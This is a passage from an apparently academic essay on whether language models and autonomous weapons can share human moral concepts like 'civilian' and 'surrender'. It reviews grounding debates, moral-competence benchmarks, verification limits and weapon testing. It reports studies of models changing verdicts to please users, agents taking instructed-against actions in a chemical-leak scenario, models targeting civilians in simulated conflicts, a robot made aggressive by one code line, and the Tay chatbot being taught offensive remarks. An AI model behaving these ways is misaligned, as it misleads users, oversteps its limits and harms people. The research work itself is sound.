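The model learns "cruel" from novels, court reports and arguments about whether a punishment was cruel or only harsh. McDowell doubted that an outsider who did not understand why people condemn cruelty could apply the word to new cases. But the model's training text contains the condemnations as well as the acts, often with people's reasons, so the model has much more information than an outsider with a list of neutral descriptions. This could explain how it applies "cruel" well without attitudes of its own,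 but it leaves open whether the model understands the evaluation, as McDowell required.

Vision-language models also learn from images, commonly from pictures with captions. The model converts both into vectors in a single space and learns to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. Training moves the vector for a photograph of a family dragging suitcases along a road closer to the one for "civilians fleeing the town" and away from the one for "infantry on parade". CLIP, the general-purpose model that van Woerden and colleagues tested on snow-covered military vehicles, learned this way. The captions already exist, so nobody has to label the pictures for training. But the photographer may have known the family were civilians only because she had talked to them, which the picture doesn't show.

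A symbol typed in by a programmer has only the connections the programmer writes for it. In SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, "red" and "block" stood for features of a simulated world because Winograd had written rules connecting the words to those features. A language model learns its connections from what millions of people wrote, including many connections that no programmer would think of.

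The spelling of a word makes as little difference to a language model as it did to the weapon that spared every `HORS_DE_COMBAT`. If someone replaced "civilian" with "Q17" throughout the training text, the model would learn to use "Q17" as people use "civilian". But anyone who questioned the model for long enough could work out that Q17s were people whom armies must not attack, whereas questioning the weapon's software would reveal only that it doesn't fire at a Q17.

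### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In 2020 they imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself.

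Suppose she reports that a stranger is wading ashore with his hands up and asks whether he is surrendering. The octopus might reply that he is, unless he has a weapon within reach. That would be good advice, but the octopus does not know that the message concerns a man.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at questions about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks wrong for language models, which often answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023. The other part of the argument does not depend on performance. They define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and they argue that nobody can recover those intentions from the words alone.

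On that definition, the octopus means nothing by its reply, because it doesn't intend to say anything about the stranger. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the narrower question of whether anything inside a language model represents things in the world. A system with no intention to communicate could still have such representations, just as a person's visual system represents edges without any intention to communicate.

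### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's dictionary problem returns for language models, with vectors in place of symbols. The vector for "civilian" is close to other vectors, but this does not obviously connect any of them to a person. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "civilian" |
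|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and things in the world | Actual civilians |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | A stored image of people at a market |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Not a member of the armed forces" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | A pilot and a controller checking whom they mean |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | An entry in a legal database |

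They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect representations to more representations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a rich supply of sensory data, such as a camera would provide, doesn't by itself make a network's states refer to anything. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Engineers train a network on millions of these recordings until it can predict how any of them will continue. The network would connect the word "civilian" to many sights and sounds, but like a language model it would only have learned to continue recordings that people had produced.

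"The Vector Grounding Problem" combines causal and historical theories of content to set two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal state must carry information about something in the world, and learning or selection must have preserved that state because carrying the information was useful.

They think language models can satisfy both conditions. People write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it. The connection is indirect, but most people also know about quarks and ancient cities only from books and other people. For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make a model's answers helpful, harmless and accurate. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about civilians, they would say the state represents civilians.

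But fine-tuning rewards answers that people judge to be true, and people are sometimes wrong. Suppose most raters wrongly believe that a civilian who works in an arms factory becomes a combatant. Training would reward that mistake, and the internal state that survived might represent the people whom raters call civilians rather than actual civilians. The army that withdrew only the weapons whose victims made the news had a similar problem.

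There is some evidence that models trained on text capture part of the world's structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, who estimated the coordinates of cities from models' internal representations with better than chance accuracy. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, an early large language model, some colour names with their numerical codes, and it then did well at producing codes for other colour names. Researchers could check these results against maps and colour charts, but to check a model's representation of "cruel", they would have to compare it with the judgements of people, who disagree about what is cruel.

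Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their position on the Brains Blog when the final version of their paper appeared in 2026. One reader replied that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple feedback controller because those states guide successful behaviour, so it is unclear why the language model is special. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison, since they don't claim that a system with representations understands anything. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

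*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding would achieve if it isn't evidence of understanding. In a weapon, it would at least provide a standard for mistakes. If an internal state of the weapon represents civilians, the weapon is mistaken when it enters that state in response to a soldier, whatever its designers say.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's representations have partly or wholly "alien" content. Training might select states that track features useful for prediction but match no human concept. A model could then apply "civilian" to the right people in every case so far and still have a different concept from the human one, because it groups people in a way no person would.

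### Reference inherited from speakers

Externalists could argue that a language model's words refer regardless of what happens inside the model. The model learned "civilian" from the writing of lawyers, refugees and soldiers, so perhaps it borrows the word's reference from them. Putnam argued that his own word "elm" referred to elms in this way, because other speakers could tell elms from beeches even though he couldn't.

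Unlike a radio relaying an order, a language model forms new sentences with the word "civilian" and can often give a reason when it disputes a claim about who is one. That makes it more like Burge's patient than the trained classifier was. But *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites earlier research in which models changed their verdicts to accommodate a user when those verdicts should have stayed the same. A patient who gave up his views about arthritis whenever someone disapproved would have a weaker claim to mean what doctors mean by the word.

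If the model does inherit reference, its word "civilian" is true of the same people as ours, though the model may still apply the word to the wrong people. The argument works less well for "excessive", because the officers and lawyers who use the word differ on which cases it covers. If expressivists are right about "wrong", the model would have to inherit an attitude of disapproval, and reading about other people's disapproval is not the same as having that attitude.

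### The "outdated picture" reply

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that some well-known arguments against machine understanding rest on an "outdated picture of AI research". One is Stahl's argument that computers cannot grasp the meaning of information. Another is the 2015 argument by the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that robots can only follow pre-programmed rules and cannot appreciate reasons. According to the essay, both ignore machine learning.

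The essay's main example is AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go well enough to beat the best human players. A chess program that learns from experience also becomes sensitive to material advantage and the safety of its king, without anyone having to write these down as rules. The essay suggests that much human moral judgement works the same way. People recoil from the abuse of a puppy without deliberating about whether it is wrong. A military network might learn from battlefield recordings and simulations, with people scoring the possible actions as more or less morally correct.

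The essay is right that machines are no longer limited to rules that someone has written down. But Stahl's conclusion was explicitly about the computers of his time, and his central premise was about taking part in the use of a language. AlphaGo doesn't do that, so language models are now a better example for the essay's purpose.

AlphaGo could also learn from results, because the rules of Go determine who has won, but no comparable result shows whether an attack was cruel. The military network would have to learn from human scores, and it would come to respond to whatever predicted those scores, which might not be the reasons people had for giving them.

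The reply also does not cover explicit ethical code. A governor that looks up prohibitions in a database fits the supposedly outdated picture, so the criticisms still apply to it.

The Gradient also proposes giving robots "machine guilt", an internal state that represents that an action was wrong and how seriously. When people blamed the robot, this state would cause it to revise how it evaluated its options, without the robot needing to feel anything. This would give its moral judgements a form of practical force, because they would change its later conduct, though only after the wrongful attack. The essay acknowledges that such robots are a long way off.

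### Right answers and moral competence

A language model may answer a moral question well only because its training text included the question and people's comments on it. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by co-author Joshua May's university, performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while competence means giving them based on morally relevant considerations.

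*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the distinction adapts Noam Chomsky's contrast between a speaker's knowledge of a language and her use of it in particular situations. It adds that current language models lack competence in a stronger sense, which would require motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Competence in the weaker sense mostly requires having the same concept as people, while the stronger sense also requires that the concept have the same practical force.

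Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on new questions and changing the details one at a time. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week should make no difference. In a military version, an examiner might describe a soldier aiming a rifle, then change the story so that he has thrown it down, and then change only the day of the week. If a model had the concept of surrender, its answer should change after the first edit but not the second. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

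In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that existing tests often point out the morally relevant features to the model. They instead assess whether the model can find those features itself, weigh them, explain what reasons the features provide, reach a coherent judgement and notice when it needs more information. A soldier who finds a driverless robot carrying a wounded man away from the front needs all of these abilities, since nobody has pointed out the relevant facts to her.

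Some recent evidence is more favourable to the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared human-written scoring guides for the analysis of moral cases with guides written by leading models. The models' guides included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones. This supports the claim that models can identify morally relevant considerations, which is part of having a moral concept. It doesn't show that those considerations would determine the models' decisions. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further, judging that the best current systems probably reason about morality better than the median person.

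### Whether verdicts survive rewording

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models use "morally worse" consistently enough for it to express a ranking. They illustrate the problem with three military targets of equal value. Attacking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A. Then no scores for wrongness could fit its judgements, because they would require:

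```
wrongness(A) > wrongness(B) > wrongness(C) > wrongness(A)
```

The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which act was worse. The acts broke seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, and came in six levels of severity. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices (5 models × 6 levels × 2 orders).

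In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets met a stricter test, which required the model to make each choice at least 90 per cent of the time. Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, but reversing the order left its results unchanged at only 3 of the 6 levels.

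Averaging the results hid much of this inconsistency. Suppose a model judges A worse 90 per cent of the time when A comes first, but only 20 per cent of the time when B comes first. The average is 55 per cent, which looks like a slight tendency to judge A worse, though the model mostly picks whichever act comes first. After Wasson and colleagues averaged over order and severity, four of the five models appeared to have stable and very similar rankings.

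If reversing the order of two descriptions changes which act a model calls worse, its use of "worse" doesn't reliably express a comparison of the acts. This is evidence that the model lacks the human concept, but it isn't decisive, because the order of moral questions also influences people and the tested models answered without the step-by-step reasoning that many current systems use. A consistent ranking wouldn't prove competence either, since a model could produce one by a process unrelated to morality.

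Libert and colleagues tested what models do, not only which act they call worse. Nine leading models acted as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent monitors an industrial plant with a developing chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would start an emergency intervention, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. Entering the code and refusing to are both defensible.

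The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same. They also varied the stakes over five levels, from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. Each model faced each combination of wording and stakes 100 times. In the most extreme case, changing only the wording took a model from almost always taking the action to almost never taking it, a difference of 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three jobs, and success in one did not predict success in another.

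This is evidence about practical force, because the models had to act on their verdicts. A soldier may hesitate over whether to obey an order, but we wouldn't expect her decision to depend on whether the order said "at once" or "immediately". However, the 99-point shift is a maximum, and an agent may be less stable in a dilemma with two defensible answers than in a clear case. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. That is a lot to infer from three scenarios, but the results are a good reason not to judge an agent by its behaviour under a single wording.

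### Language models and the laws of war

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families drafted the questions in equal shares, and people checked them against the documents. The tested models included members of all three families, which might have scored higher on questions drafted by their own family. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, averaging 95.4 per cent across the categories. Even strong models scored lower on questions about the treatment of prisoners and questions that required moral reasoning.

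One of the questions describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is "not excessive" and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would have to decide. The two officers who disagreed about the lorry would both have got the question right. The test therefore provides evidence that models have learned some of the inferences that belong to the concept of proportionality, but almost no evidence about whether they would apply "excessive" to the same attacks as a competent commander.

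Knowing the rules also does not ensure that a model follows them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act as agents in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. All three models targeted civilian objects, in breach of the principle of distinction, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o did so despite sharing the top score on the written questions. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a model may know a rule without giving it the weight it should when acting. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

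Neither test directly measured how a model responds when a commander gives it an unlawful order. The chemical-leak scenario is similar in that one person asks for an action that standing instructions forbid. But an agent may be right to intervene to prevent a spill, while it would be wrong to obey an order to shoot prisoners.

### What a weapon could carry

Most of these results come from large models, which usually run in data centres. A weapon could use one by radio, but would lose access whenever the enemy jammed the link. A weapon that had to keep working without the link would need a model small enough to run on its own computer.

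Johns and colleagues included smaller models for this reason, mostly with around ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. GPT-3 had more than a hundred billion. The smaller models' scores varied widely. Mistral 7B averaged 81.1 per cent, while the best models scored above 95. Qwen 2.5 7B Turbo, which is about the same size as Mistral 7B, scored 90.9 per cent, but the much larger Qwen 3 Next 80B scored 82.4. Size was clearly not the only factor, and newer small models may do better. An army could not rely on a large model's score and would have to test the particular model it planned to install.

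Johns and colleagues suggest training lightweight models for a narrower job, checking the output of larger planning systems for breaches of military rules. Such a model would be a learned version of Arkin's governor, and it could recognise a breach that nobody had written into a database. But if it received only a written description of the target, it would depend on the perception system as much as the governor does. If that system described a shepherd as an enemy rifleman, the model would apply the rules for enemy riflemen.

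## What proof and testing can show about ethical code

An army can't test a language model on every sentence it might receive, so it can only sample the model's behaviour. But engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that a small hand-written program, such as Arkin's governor, obeys its rules in every case. Such a proof can make a commander more certain of the code than any number of trials could, though it covers less than she might assume.

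### A proven rule and an unproven input

Charisi and colleagues describe formal verification as a comprehensive mathematical analysis of whether a system meets precisely stated requirements. The most popular method is model checking, in which software compares a requirement with every possible run of a program. Suppose a very simple governor receives three statements about a target, each true or false, and decides with one line:

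```
fire = IN_AREA and ORDERED and not PROTECTED
```

The requirement is that the weapon never fires when `PROTECTED` is true. The three inputs have eight possible combinations. `PROTECTED` is true in four of them, and `fire` is false in all four, which is a complete proof that the code meets the requirement.

Real programs are harder to check because they run over time. A governor might find that a man is not protected and release the weapon a second later, just after he has put up his hands. Testers could run the program thousands of times without producing that order of events, but a model checker that accounts for timing would find it.

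*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a program that chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. A separate planner labels each plan with the principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people, and ETHAN ranks the plans by how serious the violations are. Model checking proved that ETHAN chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the other available plans were worse. But if the planner overlooked a family having a picnic on the landing field, ETHAN would treat landing there as harmless, and choosing to do so would be consistent with the proof.

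A weapon's governor has the same weakness. Suppose engineers connect the proven rule to a detector that recognises 98 of every 100 surrendering people. The weapon holds its fire for those 98 because `PROTECTED` is true, but it may shoot the other 2, for whom `PROTECTED` is false. The proof is still correct, because it establishes only that the weapon does not fire when `PROTECTED` is true.

Engineers can bring the detector into the analysis by assuming a rate of error. If it misses 2 per cent of surrendering people, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it recognises all of the next *n* people who surrender is:

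```
0.98^n      n = 10: 82%      n = 35: 49%      n = 100: 13%
```

If a weapon misses 2 per cent of surrenders and the misses are independent, then by the thirty-fifth surrender it has more likely than not missed at least one. The arithmetic is certain, but the 2 per cent has to come from trials, and the misses may not be independent.

Dennis and Fisher propose building ethical machines with one module that applies the rules and others that supply the evidence, so that engineers could verify the first separately from the accuracy of the rest. They also point out that a programmer can implement a stated rule wrongly or state a rule that does not reflect our values. Verification against the stated rule catches only the first mistake. A proof that Arkin's governor followed the logical form of its cultural proximity rule would not show that this form matched the rule's description beside it.

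Learned components are harder to verify. Charisi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that engineers would need a symbolic representation of what such a component had learned, and that fully verifying a complete, complex system was probably unrealistic. They suggested that engineers prove what they can about the core parts.

### A choice that no program can always make

Some critics argue that a machine could have perfect information and still be unable to find the right action. Their arguments rest on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the result that no program can solve it in every case. The proof is short:

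1. Suppose a program H correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether that program stops on that input.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If it would stop, D runs for ever. If it would not, D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H predicts that D stops, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D runs for ever, D stops.
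4. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, apply this result to a series of trolley problems. In an early case, you shoot a woman who is trying to divert a runaway trolley towards some workers, but you don't know that rust has already jammed the switch. A person would fail as easily as a machine, because the relevant fact is hidden. They then construct a case in which one choice is clearly better, all the information is available, and nothing depends on chance.

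The same woman, who claims to have reformed, has written software to control the switch and hands over its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it could ever send a train towards people working on the track. She also promises that the software always finishes quickly. The guard's task is still impossible to perform in every case:

1. Take any program B, with an input, for which we want to know whether it stops.
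2. Write switch software that, when it receives a sequence of *n* signals, runs B for *n* steps.
3. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it sets the switch safely.
4. The software always finishes quickly, because it never runs B for more than *n* steps.
5. Some sequence of signals makes the software dangerous if B eventually stops, and no sequence does if B never stops.
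6. A guard that could always judge such software could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

In one military scenario, drones land on convoys of self-driving vehicles and inspect the autopilots. The drones must destroy a convoy if and only if terrorists have corrupted its software. No program could make this choice correctly every time.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a guard that must judge every possible program. Any such guard will give a wrong answer, or none, for some programs. It may still judge most real software correctly, and Englert and colleagues accept that the bad cases might be rare and artificial. An engineer has a much easier task if she only has to verify one governor that she wrote with verification in mind.

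The construction also needs signal sequences of unlimited length. If the switch accepts exactly 20 on-or-off signals, there are about a million possible sequences (2^20), and the guard can try them all. With 300 signals, there are about 2 × 10^90, far more than any computer could try one by one. Real machines have limited memory and inputs, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but checking them may still be impractical.

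Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem covers only what programs compute, while whether a machine is moral may also depend on how quickly it computes. Fox imagines a self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren aboard and less than a second to avoid a cliff. A machine that always took too long to decide would not be moral, however good its eventual answers. If moral machines must work within a time limit, Rice's theorem does not prove that they are impossible to identify, though Fox adds that this does not prove they can be identified.

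Englert and colleagues recommend a practical way around much of the problem. A manufacturer would have to supply the software, a specification, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is routine even when finding one is hard. If the specification described the danger correctly, a guard that released the woman only when she supplied a valid proof would never release her with dangerous software. It might detain her unfairly if her software was safe but she had no proof.

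The halting-problem argument deliberately includes no claim about how well a human guard would do. Nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem, and most people would do badly with a thousand pages of code. The argument therefore shows no difference in meaning between a machine guard's rule and a human's. A guard could understand what makes software dangerous and still be unable to work out whether a particular program is dangerous.

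### The drone that might never decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting problem to the drone's own reasoning. A drone has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, especially aircraft, to minimise collateral damage, and to respect international law. It has decided to strike an airbase when a group of civilians, apparently human shields, gathers beside the target. Unless the drone reaches a new decision, it will carry out the old one. The argument continues:

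1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in all circumstances and within the time available.
2. To guarantee that the drone will do so, a separate "Moral Checking Machine" would have to determine in advance whether its calculation will finish.
3. The halting problem rules out such a machine.
4. The drone might therefore hit the civilians only because it was still calculating.
5. So the drone is not a moral agent.

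The third step does not follow, because the halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program, and this checker needs to work for only one program. Many programs can be proved to finish. A typical image classifier performs the same number of calculations on every picture, so engineers know how long it will take even if what such machines have learned is inscrutable, as Passamonti stresses.

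Designers could also add a timer that runs separately from the calculation and cancels the strike if the drone has not decided within two seconds. This would spare the civilians, although Passamonti might reply, perhaps rightly, that cancelling a strike because time has run out is not a moral decision. Someone would still have to choose the time limit and the default action. Cancelling is not always safer, since a drone about to intercept a missile heading for a hospital should probably carry on.

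The comparison with people is weak too. Passamonti asserts that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue, but gives no evidence. People sometimes freeze, and if the operator froze, the strike would still go ahead. The argument also covers only machines that learn their moral principles from data. Passamonti leaves open whether it applies to machines with rules written in, such as Arkin's governor.

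### Turning an ethical robot against the person it helps

A proof applies to the program that engineers analysed, and someone may change that program later. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how small a change could make an ethical robot behave badly. They used two humanoid Nao robots, one standing in for a human and the other acting as its assistant. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect, and only the assistant knew which was which. The robot playing the human walked towards one button but would switch if the assistant pointed to the other.

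About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up. It then gave each robot a score based on its distance *d* from the incorrect button:

```
q = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 × (d - 0.25)))
```

A robot standing on the incorrect button scores about 0.08, and one well away from it scores nearly 1. A single line of code then determined which score mattered. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line between experiments:

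| Version | What the assistant maximised | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does not interfere | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walks to the correct button itself | Walks to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the incorrect button | Does nothing |

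The aggressive version gained nothing for itself. It used its prediction that the human would follow its advice to make her lose.

This was a small demonstration, with three runs shown for each condition and a "human" programmed to obey. Vanderelst and Winfield also claim that people can always build an unethical robot by exploiting the abilities an ethical one needs. Three laboratory games cannot establish that, but the reasoning is persuasive, because a robot must predict what will hurt someone to protect her. A learned network may have no single line of code to reverse, though someone could retrain it.

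All three versions represented the buttons and the human's goal in the same way. The change affected only practical force, as switching `False` to `True` would in the rule about people who are hors de combat.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making a robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it could operate. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires law as well as engineering. Klincewicz also worries that complex ethical software is easier to hijack. An attacker does not always need access to the code. Charisi and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation. Users taught it to make offensive remarks, and Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after its launch in 2016.

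### What tests add, and what they take for granted

Testing can cover the cameras, the weather and the learned detector, which a proof about the rules leaves out. Charisi and colleagues note that testing is less exhaustive than proof but can cover many more scenarios. Even a perfect result does not prove that a detector never misses a surrender. If testers stage 100 surrenders, a detector that misses 3 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of recognising them all. To rule out a miss rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 surrenders without a miss.

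A detector's average accuracy can also be higher than its accuracy in the conditions where it is used. The detector that recognised 98 of 100 people might have recognised all 80 who surrendered in daylight but only 18 of the 20 who surrendered at dusk. A unit that attacks at dusk should then expect it to miss 10 per cent of the people who surrender, not 2 per cent.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* uses a rifle to illustrate this point. How often the rifle jams depends on whether a soldier fires it in a laboratory, a forest, a swamp or a sandy desert. It also depends on the soldier, since a trained marine will keep sand out of the mechanism.

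The article's other example is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view, whether military or civilian. Suppose that in 100 launches it hits the strongest source every time, but 30 of those sources are radars at civilian airports. It is 100 per cent reliable at hitting the strongest source but only 70 per cent reliable at hitting military radars. The article calls such errors predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who used the missile in the wrong place. Blaming them is fair if they knew what the missile homes in on. But if its software labelled every strong source `MILITARY_RADAR`, and the manufacturer reported only the 100 per cent figure, a commander might not realise that she had to keep it away from airports.

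Testers have to interpret the rule before they can count misses. Suppose ten more soldiers in the surrender trial dropped their rifles and knelt without raising their hands, and the detector ignored them. The testers did not count this as surrendering, so they recorded 2 misses out of 100. An officer who did count it would record 12 out of 110, or about 11 per cent, from the same recordings. If the designers and the testers share the narrower interpretation, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

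In the "ethical Turing test" that Charisi and colleagues discuss, a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. The test explicitly uses the ethicist's interpretation as the standard, and somebody must decide how similar the choices have to be. The same machine might well have failed against a different ethicist who interpreted a word like "excessive" differently.

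### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

DARPA has tried to put numbers on such judgements. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military tasks and for how ready autonomous weapons are to perform them. The researchers would break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into measurable quantities. They would also build software that could generate many variations of a simulated attack. The plan was for two phases over 24 months, with three measures of a benchmark's quality:

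- *Coverage* is the share of scenarios and systems that the benchmark can evaluate.
- *Repeatability* concerns how much its scores change when a scenario changes slightly.
- *Compactness* is the smallest number of dimensions it needs to keep 90 per cent of the coverage achieved in the first phase.

A benchmark's scores should be repeatable, since a score that changed with the colour of the sky would be useless. But the scores should change when a small detail makes a great moral difference, such as whether a wounded man's hand is moving towards a grenade. The benchmark's designers must therefore already know which details matter to the rule.

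The programme aimed to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they recognise objects. A good score would therefore not show whether a weapon could tell who was surrendering. DARPA also planned for an advisory group to help assess how ethical the simulated scenes and the weapons' behaviour were, so the scores would depend partly on how that group interpreted the principles. They would also depend on military priorities, because adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of the programme's work.

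In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, including the University of New South Wales and Lockheed Martin, whose staff worked with Arkin on a readiness score. Arizona State University shares the New South Wales contract (*ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, ASU News, 2025). Another contractor, CoVar, received $8 million (*Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

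If the 24 months began around the time of that announcement, the programme should be near the end of its second phase in October 2026. Its undated official page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, lists its aims but no results. It is still unclear whether anyone can measure ethical difficulty this way.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose an autonomous weapon has shot a man who was surrendering, and investigators want to know why. Charisi and colleagues propose fitting robots with an "ethical black box", which would record the internal states of the ethical governor much as a flight recorder stores data about an aircraft. Englert and colleagues would have each machine sign its log with a secret key held in its hardware, so that anyone could read the log but nobody could forge an entry. With such a record, the investigators could look for four kinds of failure:

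| Failure | What the record might show | Best safeguard | Would sharing our concept of surrender prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | The program had registered the surrender but fired anyway | Formal verification | No |
| Perception | Smoke hid the man's raised hands | Tests in realistic conditions | Not directly |
| Interpretation | The camera saw him kneel, but the software did not count kneeling as surrender | Comparison with people's judgements in new cases | Often |
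| Tampering | Someone had altered the approved program | Secure hardware and control of access | No |

A weapon that shared the soldier's concept of surrender could recognize that a kneeling man with empty hands might be surrendering, even if none of its training examples showed anyone kneeling. But some disputes would remain, like the one between the two officers about the lorry.

People who understand the rule perfectly also make errors of logic and perception. A soldier can confuse two prisoners' names and report the wrong one as escaped, or fire at a man because dust hides his white flag. Her understanding may still help indirectly, since if she knows that dust can hide a flag, she can wait for the dust to settle.

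Protection against tampering depends more on whether a moral reason affects what the weapon does than on whether the weapon shares the human concept behind it. A weapon that treated prisoners' captivity as a reason to spare them, as a soldier can, might resist an unlawful command to shoot them. But an intruder who could rewrite the code that made the weapon act on that reason would remove the resistance, even if the weapon could still identify the prisoners accurately.

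## Whether correct behaviour would be enough

A prisoner whom a weapon spares is alive whether or not the weapon had any idea what a prisoner is. Many defenders of autonomous weapons conclude that only the weapon's behaviour matters. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of war exist to protect people from certain kinds of harm.
2. Whether a person suffers that harm depends on what a weapon does, not on what its symbols mean.
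3. Some autonomous weapons will obey the laws at least as well as the soldiers who would otherwise do the job.
4. So these weapons would protect people at least as well, and doubts about what their symbols mean are no reason not to use them.

The first step is a claim about what the laws are for, and protection is the only purpose it includes. The third step is a prediction about technology.

### Soldiers as the standard

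In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin defends the prediction by comparing robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He thinks robots could eventually have better sensors than people and combine information from more sources before firing. They would not have to interpret new information to fit their expectations, as the crew of the USS Vincennes may have done when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could report any violations they saw, and their presence alone might prevent some.

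His main evidence about soldiers comes from an anonymous survey of 1,320 American soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006, carried out for the Army's Surgeon General. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, and more than a third said that torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information. Other answers were no more reassuring:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
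|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

These figures show that soldiers often fall short of the standards their armies profess, but they do not include the rate needed for Arkin's comparison. The survey counted unnecessary damage to property, or hitting or kicking a noncombatant, as mistreatment. It did not measure how often soldiers unlawfully killed people, and nobody has a corresponding figure for robots. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the marines did not agree that their leaders had made clear they must not mistreat noncombatants, so better leadership might also reduce mistreatment.

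Arkin also mentions a study of American troops in the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions, though 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned the figure. If many soldiers are reluctant to kill, their reluctance has presumably saved some people whom the law protects, and a robot would not have it.

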